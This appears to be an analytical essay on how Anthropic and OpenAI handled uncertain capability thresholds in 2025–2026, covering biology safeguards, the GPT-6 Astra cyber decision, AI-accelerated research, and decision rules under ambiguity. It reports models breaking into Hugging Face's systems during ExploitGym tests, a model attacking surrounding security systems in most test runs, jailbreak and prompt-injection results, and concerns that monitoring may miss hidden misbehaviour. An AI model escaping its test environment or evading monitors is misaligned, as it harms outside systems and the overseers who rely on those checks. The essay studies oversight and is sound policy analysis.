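Two releases in 2025 show how companies handled this kind of doubt. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Its tests had included expert red teaming and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had reached the lower threshold, for known weapons, but could not rule it out.

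In July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, and treated it as having High capability in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. Anthropic's policy had required this response to doubt, but OpenAI's framework would have let its leaders wait for stronger evidence.

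Both companies released their models, but added safeguards because of the doubt. OpenAI added monitors for biology-related conversations and trained the model to refuse more of them. Anthropic added classifiers and tighter security, and it expected the security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security. Filters also blocked users' harmless questions, most visibly in a later release. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists, but blocking the queries let it offer the model to everyone else.

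Later models make the Opus 4 decision look sensible. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the lower threshold as "likely crossed" by April 2026, and by June Anthropic was treating Mythos 5 as having the ability. Anthropic therefore had the protections in place about a year before it would have needed them under a rule that required them only once the ability had been shown. This doesn't prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because if models kept improving, any company that imposed safeguards early enough would eventually appear to have been right. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High a few weeks after ChatGPT Agent, but this was again a precaution and did not settle the earlier doubt.

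The protections were also less complete than the decision implied. A ruling-out rule can require safeguards but can't ensure that they are switched on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that 133 million conversations with contractors had run without the biology filters over eleven months.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, which covers new weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main figures from the system card. Teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, and graders then scored the teams' reports.

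Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also misjudged which technical details mattered and overestimated how new its ideas were.

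Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way about Opus 5.5 in September. That model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong post on warning levels objects to this form of argument. A developer needs evidence of nearly the whole path to a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it hasn't. The post argues that this biases decisions towards "not crossed" even when everyone acts in good faith.

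If a model cannot do one step, that can be a good reason to place it below the threshold, provided attackers could not do the step themselves. A model with poor judgment does not replace a world-leading specialist, because judgment is much of what the specialist provides. But the threshold assumes a well-funded team with some scientific training, and such a team might correct some of the model's mistakes. That conclusion therefore depends on how well capable users can compensate for the model's weaknesses, and a list of the weaknesses alone doesn't show this.

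Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thought this modest improvement was unlikely to have put the model over the threshold. But he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered it, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Probably no single figure measures the ability to replace a specialist, but Anthropic could still have said before the tests what pattern of results would meet the threshold, such as two teams scoring 6 or more for feasibility. Without such a statement, readers can't tell how close a 3 was to the threshold, and they would find it hard to notice if the company's standard changed from one model to the next.

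The finding probably changed little for the public version of the model. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to respond mainly by applying its existing protections to a wider set of biological uses, and it had already put expanded biology safeguards on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them. The larger difference would be in security, because Anthropic's non-binding recommendations for the industry at this threshold include defences against well-resourced attackers.

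### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic reworded the higher biology threshold during 2026, while its models were getting closer to it.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" to make and use a new weapon | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts, from design to deployment |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
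| Baseline for comparison | Not stated in the definition | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The change in the first row makes the threshold harder to reach, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a specialist. The change in the last row makes it easier, because a less destructive weapon now counts. The May revision introduced the test of replacing specialists. Anthropic called that revision a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of company documents. In its own version history, the company wrote that the update "revises" the threshold to follow the threat more closely.

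Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, and the system card for Mythos 5 followed two weeks later. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the February phrase "significantly help". Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the February threshold, which also required potential damage far beyond COVID-19. But the published wording leaves open whether the revision decided the outcome.

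One can reasonably defend the new text because "significantly help" is vague, and experts can more easily judge whether a model does the work of a specialist they know. Mowshowitz still worried that Anthropic would now consider only whether a model can replace scarce experts and neglect other routes to a new weapon. He also expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. Anthropic lists its AI-research threshold, too, as updated over the same period as the novel-weapons threshold.

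Anthropic could address much of the suspicion about a wording change by judging the next release under both the old and new wording. If the results matched, the rewording would not have affected the decision. If they differed, the company would have to openly defend a change that affected the decision about a particular model.

### Fixed numbers or judgment

The main argument for fixed numerical thresholds is that people reason badly about a release they want to make. Mowshowitz thinks companies should expect to rationalise when they are in a hurry. He would honour a threshold even when crossing it seems not to count, and would require much stronger reasons than companies now do before loosening a rule, especially with a release pending. A number set beforehand also lets outsiders check the decision without trusting the company's judgement of how worrying the results are.

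A fixed number can easily measure the wrong thing. Mythos 5.1 did well on the long virology tasks but poorly in the red teaming. If Anthropic's 0.80 mark on those tasks had been a binding trigger for the higher threshold, Anthropic would have had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. The outside reviewers criticized Anthropic's methods but agreed that the model probably had not crossed it. A trigger that goes off too often also gives the company a respectable reason to abandon it.

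Judgment has worked better so far than its critics might have predicted. Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Fable 5 all received safeguards that a strict showing rule would not have required. Mowshowitz himself says that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions, and he expects them to treat an obviously risky model as over the line even if it technically isn't. In these cases, though, caution meant adding filters to a model that the company could still sell. They are weak evidence of what the same companies would do if caution meant not releasing the model at all, as in the harder disputes over AI research and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

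As a compromise, the LessWrong post proposes that developers keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them, based on measures such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how much correction the model needs. Developers would commit to these levels in advance. Partial evidence would then count as a reason for more protection, and developers would have to justify not acting on it.

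Warning levels would work best if they triggered scrutiny instead of a verdict. Suppose Anthropic had announced before testing Mythos 5.2 that it would bring in outside assessors if the estimated saving exceeded ten working days. The 15-day estimate would have triggered that review, and the company could still have concluded, after seeing the assessors' findings, that the model fell short of the capability threshold. A poorly chosen number would then lead to an unnecessary review, which is much less harmful than an unnecessary ban or a missed danger.

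An independent assessment would also fill a gap that the reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision found "highly concerning". Anthropic had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks, including autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks. The reviewers wanted an assessor to see all the non-public data behind the decision and publish a conclusion, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had done for a recent Anthropic risk report.

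## Two cases in which tests could not settle the question

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because of doubts about biology, but both could still sell their models and train new ones. In 2026, each company recorded a doubt that was harder to act on, because the danger could arise inside the company before any customer used the model. OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra could carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic could not rule out that its models were speeding up AI research enough to count as dangerous under its policy. OpenAI paused some work within a day and had an answer in 25 days. Anthropic's doubt lasted nine months, and the company released several stronger models in that time.

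### How OpenAI acted on its doubt about Astra

OpenAI was already tightening its security when the doubt arose. In July, models it was testing on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can build working attacks on software flaws, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later. Astra took no part in it. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and an unreleased model that the company has since deactivated.

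OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, a day after the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

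At that point OpenAI had a few days of test results and some expert assessments. As with ChatGPT Agent, its leaders could probably have waited for firmer evidence. Instead they paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and extended monitoring to all use of the model as an agent. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

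OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave a fuller account. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20 per cent.

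If the new monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An unresolved doubt in a risk report usually has no such automatic effect.

### How much of the pause came from the doubt

OpenAI has described the causes of the pause in different ways. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The same article noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgent need to raise standards and prepare for similar developments outside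 the company.

By September the company was giving the incident more weight. A spokesperson told Forlini that the release had slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. The order of events also suggests that the incident delayed the release. OpenAI had restricted its research computers immediately after the break-in, and in the week of the Astra announcement its staff told a security conference that they were "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

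The incident was probably the main cause of the two-week training pause. The written doubt about Astra more clearly caused the measures specific to that model. OpenAI applied the strictest security rules to Astra's workloads, halted those that fell short, and monitored the model whenever it used tools. Both the incident and the doubt contributed to the hold on the largest training run. Without the incident, the doubt might have led only to the measures specific to Astra, but OpenAI took those before it had confirmed the ability.

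OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the answer on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the benchmark material in training, so it built a second version of the benchmark from 20 more recent flaws. During this second test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into complete attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

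In the same announcement, the company judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, but gave advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It planned to widen access for defenders later through the Daybreak Blue programme.

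### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

The finding that Astra was Critical did not prevent its release, because the framework allows a company to release a Critical model if its safeguards are good enough. The doubt therefore shifted from what Astra could do to whether its safeguards would hold.

In OpenAI's best-known result, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, in which attackers word prompts to get around a model's refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models had generated the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier models, so lower scores for those models were expected. However, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker it had not used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra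 had just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

As Forlini pointed out, Astra still complied with 8.5 per cent of the requests. If ten such prompts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent. Real attackers would have a harder time, because OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers and account checks that protect the public version. The system card also includes a tougher test, in which an attacker adapts over a conversation and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. Astra improved on earlier models there too.

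Other tests concerned what Astra might do without a malicious user. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. The result is directly relevant because the July incident involved this kind of behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about situations that don't resemble that incident.

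OpenAI acknowledged this on 9 September, six days after the release, when it revised the system card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and how the ExploitGym test related to training. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider the remaining failures, the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring. Staff may well have discussed these points before the launch, but the original card gave outside readers less reason for doubt than OpenAI later thought appropriate.

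OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed on the day of release that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Monitoring was one of the three safeguards on which the August plan relied, along with alignment and security. OpenAI said it regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and that Astra was better aligned. It partly cited a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model can draw fewer flags because it misbehaves less or because its misbehaviour is harder to spot. The ExploitGym result is better evidence on this point, since an attempt to attack a security system shows up in the model's actions.

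All the refusal and misbehaviour figures above come from OpenAI's own tests. The company also used external jailbreak testers and worked with Gray Swan, which makes automated attack tools, on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over the model. On OpenAI's internal version of that test, the share of attacks that Astra resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. This cut the failure rate to about one-eighteenth of what it was, but a model that reads thousands of hostile pages would still sometimes fail.

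### Anthropic's doubt about AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives two reasons for concern about very rapid progress in AI research. Such progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries if people control it, and the AI systems doing the research could themselves cause a catastrophe if they have dangerous aims. Rapid progress is a particular concern because it could produce many further risks.

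Under the policy in force until February 2026, a model reached the lower of two thresholds in this area if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Automated tests were already losing their value when the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, because all of its research tests were close to saturation. Among staff who used the model heavily, the median estimate was that it had doubled their output.

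Claude Opus 4.6 made the problem worse. Anthropic wrote on 10 February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Because of this doubt, the company wrote the sabotage risk report that a crossing would have required, without first settling whether the model had crossed. It also rated the risk from automated research "very low" and judged that Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" the work needed. Because the tests were saturated, this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

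METR criticised almost everything about the survey. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the wording could influence replies. METR had found in earlier research that people's estimates in answer to such questions are often far from what is measured. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it.

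The miscount makes little statistical difference. By the same calculation as for the biology experts, if all 16 employees had answered no, up to 17 per cent of similar employees could still disagree. With 15 answers, the limit is 18 per cent. The objection about partial automation is much more serious, because even a larger or better-worded survey about whether the model could replace researchers would miss a large speed-up from the model assisting them.

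METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence, but more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but some of the best support for it arrived after Anthropic had decided. METR published its review on 8 May, about three months after the finding it criticised.

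### A threshold about pace

Anthropic's newer policy addressed the gap by using the speed of progress as a criterion. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the automation of AI research explains this, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment and was giving her own views.

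No test of a single model can show whether a company has met these conditions. Someone has to choose a measure of progress, estimate a trend over many months and decide when AI assistance began. The threshold is also easy to confuse with staff productivity.

Cotra's model shows how far apart the two can be. She treats a model's overall capability as the product of the computing used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. Suppose better methods accounted for half of the growth in capability before AI began to help. If computing keeps growing at its old pace, progress in methods must triple for the total to double. If methods accounted for two thirds, it must rise 2.5 times. But finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing for experiments has not sped up, the speed-up in methods is only the square root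 of the speed-up in researchers' work:

speed-up in researchers' work = (speed-up in methods)²

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which would require researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She thinks researchers would now need to work closer to 10 times as fast, because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

The same arithmetic makes Anthropic's earlier position look reasonable. If Opus 4.5 doubled researchers' output, it would have made progress in methods about 1.4 times as fast and sped up overall progress by only 20 to 30 per cent. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher writing independently, estimated in July that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output at Anthropic. He started from the company's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in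 2021–2024. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions, and even a correct estimate would not show that overall progress had doubled.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The report also said that an unreleased system, Model 2, was noticeably better than Claude Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Staff used both models heavily for coding, data generation and work as agents. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Keeping Model 2 internal is therefore not evidence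 of caution, and it would have done little to reduce the risk from faster research, since the acceleration comes from use inside the company.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which had read the private version, found it less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

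That criticism seems right. "Not yet" was probably a fair statement of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how small the gap was compared with the error in the estimate. A reader of the public report would have known the company was less confident but could still have thought the threshold was some way off. METR judged that the risk from the July models was low and that they might already have crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which a company can pass before the danger becomes large.

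METR's criticism became public on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

### METR's estimate of November 2026

METR published the criticism alongside a much larger work, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks a small team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training and computing, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

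The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. After October 2025, scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Reading that interval as a rough probability distribution gives a chance of about 35 to 55 per cent that the true figure was above 2. The evidence could neither show nor rule out that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, so the answer depended on who carried the burden of proof.

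Even this interval understates the doubt, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are gives figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, so a slow baseline would matter a good deal. But AI may already have been helping during METR's baseline period, in which case the comparison would understate the speed-up.

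METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees had said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But by Cotra's calculation, doubling overall progress would require a speedup of roughly that size.

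Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case and have to trust METR's judgement on it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and publishing methods for faster AI research could itself increase the risk that the threshold is about.

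### Mythos 5.2 and the statement of 10 November

The final stage took less than two weeks. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment followed on 5 November. The next day, Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

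On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It had judged in the system card that the threshold did not apply. A day later it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Mowshowitz objected strongly to the system card's judgement. He had found METR's result unsurprising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he pointed out that Anthropic's system cards had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for a later, smaller model. Adding newer internal models brought the estimate to about 1.9 times.

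Anthropic seems to have based the release on a narrower question than its policy required. The card and the filing are consistent if the card dealt only with progress Anthropic had already observed, but the policy also counts expected progress, and the company presumably had much the same expectations on the 9th as on the 10th. METR's work may have prompted the change, although Anthropic had warned investors before METR published. A misleading statement in a securities filing can also lead to legal liability, which may have encouraged plainer wording there than in a system card.

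### What each doubt led to

| | GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt recorded | 7 August 2026 | 10 February 2026 |
| Company's answer | Met, 1 September | Met on expectation, 10 November |
| Measures while in doubt | Paused work, stricter security, wider monitoring | Sabotage risk report, continued monitoring, access for METR |
| Who pressed the issue | OpenAI itself | METR, Cotra, Mowshowitz |
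| Reported cost | Delayed training and release, about 20 per cent more computing where monitored | Staff time and disclosure, but no broad slowdown |
| Release | 3 September, with limited cyber access | Several during the doubt, the last on 9 November |

In both cases the company eventually concluded that it had reached the threshold, so it would have been a mistake to treat the warning "We cannot rule it out" as routine caution. Two cases are too few to show how often such doubts prove correct, and models are improving so fast that many doubts about thresholds will prove correct if one waits long enough.

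OpenAI's measures also changed the product people received. Astra came with better-tested refusals, monitoring and restricted access, and some of this work took place during the delay. Anthropic's doubt mainly led to better information. METR had unusually deep access and its findings are valuable, but Anthropic did not respond to them by announcing any limit on its use of its models for research before the threshold was met. The company delayed training its next model only at the end of November.

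### Why the companies acted differently

The nature of the threats explains much of the difference. One successful break-in to a hardened browser proves that a model can do it, and that can settle much of the question. A doubling of research speed shows up only as a change in a trend, and analysts can draw the trend in several defensible ways. OpenAI could therefore get an answer in weeks, while METR, with more time and far more data, still had a range from 1.3 to 3.

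The remedies also differ. OpenAI could isolate Astra, filter requests and limit who used its cyber functions, and then continue. Anthropic would have had to give its own researchers less help from the models, or slow development in some other way, because filters for customers do not affect AI-accelerated research inside a company.

Anthropic's behaviour elsewhere supports this explanation. In June it had released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and an executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. Anthropic thus accepted limits on a release when the threat was cyberattack, which a general lack of caution would not explain. Still, the nature of the threat explains the slow answer better than it explains the lack of interim measures. Anthropic could have restricted some internal uses while it was unsure, as OpenAI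 did.

The wording of the policies only partly explains the companies' decisions. OpenAI's framework helps explain why the company required strong safeguards during development once it treated Astra as possibly Critical, but not why it acted before tests had shown the ability, since the text allowed it to wait. The wording probably mattered more at Anthropic, whose ruling-out rule was still in force on 10 February. Two weeks later the company replaced that rule, and the doubt no longer led automatically to stronger protection. OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise its framework, after the first case in which Critical capability had become a practical issue. Companies can rewrite these policies within weeks of finding them difficult to apply, so the wording is itself partly a result of their choices.

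Recent incidents clearly mattered at OpenAI, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had disclosed its own cases of models getting into outside systems only a week before OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that Meta had reported similar problems. Anthropic responded to its incidents by raising its rating for misalignment risk, but they concerned cybersecurity and containment, as OpenAI's did, and gave little evidence about the pace of research. No comparable accident drew attention to the acceleration, and because the change was gradual, there was no particular day on which managers had to act.

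Critics find commercial cost the most natural explanation. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. A limit on AI-assisted research would then damage the core of its business. OpenAI gave up some weeks and some sales. It regards cyber defence as an important source of revenue, so it had a commercial interest in the restricted functions, but it could expect to sell them later.

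Anthropic has offered a different reason for not slowing down alone, which is that the least careful developers would then set the pace. It gave the same reason for dropping its pause commitment. The company called for a global pause in a June blog post, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not adopt the main parts of this slowdown by itself.

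Under either explanation, Anthropic would have done what it did, which was to warn about acceleration, ask everyone to slow down and continue in the meantime. No published document shows which weighed more in the decision. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can accept a delay of several weeks while competitors continue, which weakens any claim that acting alone is impossible. It is much weaker evidence that a company would accept an open-ended limit on its own research. OpenAI's framework also covers AI self-improvement, and a doubt in that category would be more comparable to Anthropic's than the Astra case was.

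## Rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown

People who agree on how uncertain a danger is can still disagree about whether to release a model, because they may use different rules for deciding under that uncertainty. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several such rules, and a small example shows how much the resulting decisions can differ.

Suppose a developer does not know whether a model's safeguards will hold. It can release the model to everyone, release it to a limited group, or not release it. The payoffs are invented numbers that measure the benefits and harms to everyone affected on a single scale.

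| | If safeguards hold | If safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −100 |
| Limited release | 6 | −20 |
| Holding | 0 | 0 |

Decision theorists usually start by discarding dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. This step rules out none of the three options here, because full release is best if the safeguards work, holding the model back is best if they fail, and limited release beats holding back in the first case and full release in the second. Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that there is no single best way to choose among the options that remain. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who called situations with a best rule "rare and uninteresting".

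### Expected value

The most familiar rule is to multiply each payoff by its probability, add the results and choose the option with the highest total. If p is the chance that the safeguards fail, the totals are:

Full release: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

Limited release: 6(1 − p) − 20p = 6 − 26p

Holding: 0

At a 2 per cent chance of failure, full release is worth 7.8, limited release 5.48 and holding 0, so full release is best under the rule. Limited release becomes best when the chance of failure rises above about 4.8 per cent, and holding becomes best above about 23 per cent.

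The main objection is that nobody knows the probability of failure, because there is no long record to calculate it from. Manski calls conclusions that rest on strong, poorly supported assumptions "incredible certitude", and a bare "2 per cent" could easily be an example. Treating the possibilities as equally likely doesn't solve this, because the answer then depends on how finely someone divides them. With one way to hold and one way to fail, the chance of failure is 50 per cent, but with four ways to hold and one to fail, it is 20 per cent.

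Defenders of expected value can reply that the developer needs to judge only whether the chance of failure is above or below 4.8 per cent, not its exact value. This works well when all the reasonable estimates fall on one side of that threshold, but less well when they fall on both sides or the size of the loss is also in doubt. If the loss from a failed full release were 1,000 instead of 100, the expected value of full release would be −10.2 at the same 2 per cent chance of failure, and the threshold would fall to about 0.4 per cent.

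More detailed models can account for some of this uncertainty. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats a frontier release as a game between defenders and attackers. For each step from one model to the next, it repeats the calculation with 150 random draws of the uncertain inputs. In its detailed analysis of the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, giving defenders the new model first was the best strategy across the full range of costs examined. This somewhat supports limited release, but someone still had to choose the distributions for the random draws.

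### Ellsberg's urns

Many people treat an unknown probability differently from a known one. The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg showed this with two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100.

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the known urn to the unknown one, whether they were betting on red or on black. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has less than a 50 per cent chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100 per cent.

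Confusion is a poor explanation for this pattern of choices. Ellsberg offered the choices to leading decision theorists, including Leonard Savage, whose axioms for expected utility rule the pattern out. Savage chose in violation of his own axioms and did not change his mind on reflection. A minority of people preferred the unknown urn, a preference Ellsberg considered equally reasonable.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg concluded that many people act as if the worst outcomes were "somewhat more likely" than their best estimates. He proposed scoring each option like this:

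score = ρ × (expected value at the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value in the range)

ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures confidence in the best estimate. Suppose the developer's best estimate of failure is 2 per cent, but it considers anything from 1 to 20 per cent reasonable. At 20 per cent, full release is worth −12 and limited release 0.8. A developer with ρ = 0.7 would score full release at about 1.9 and limited release at about 4.1, so it would choose limited release. It would choose full release only if ρ were above about 0.85.

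Ellsberg's formula therefore gives residual uncertainty a direct effect on the decision, even when the developer can't learn more before choosing.

It is less clear how strong this caution is in practice. Many laboratory studies have reproduced Ellsberg's pattern, but Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, found that aversion to unknown odds was only a secondary phenomenon. Even if everyone preferred known odds, that would not show that a company should.

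### Choosing with a range of probabilities

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave caution about unknown odds an exact form in 1989. Their rule, maxmin expected utility, starts with a set of probability distributions instead of one. For each option, the decision-maker finds the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives, then chooses the option for which this figure is highest. In symbols, with u for utility, the value of an option f is:

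J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

C is the set of distributions. This is Ellsberg's score with no weight on the best estimate.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if following this rule. Under the distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two options must find a random mixture of them at least as good as either. With the unknown urn, for example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black has exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. A cautious person may therefore prefer the mixture to either bet.

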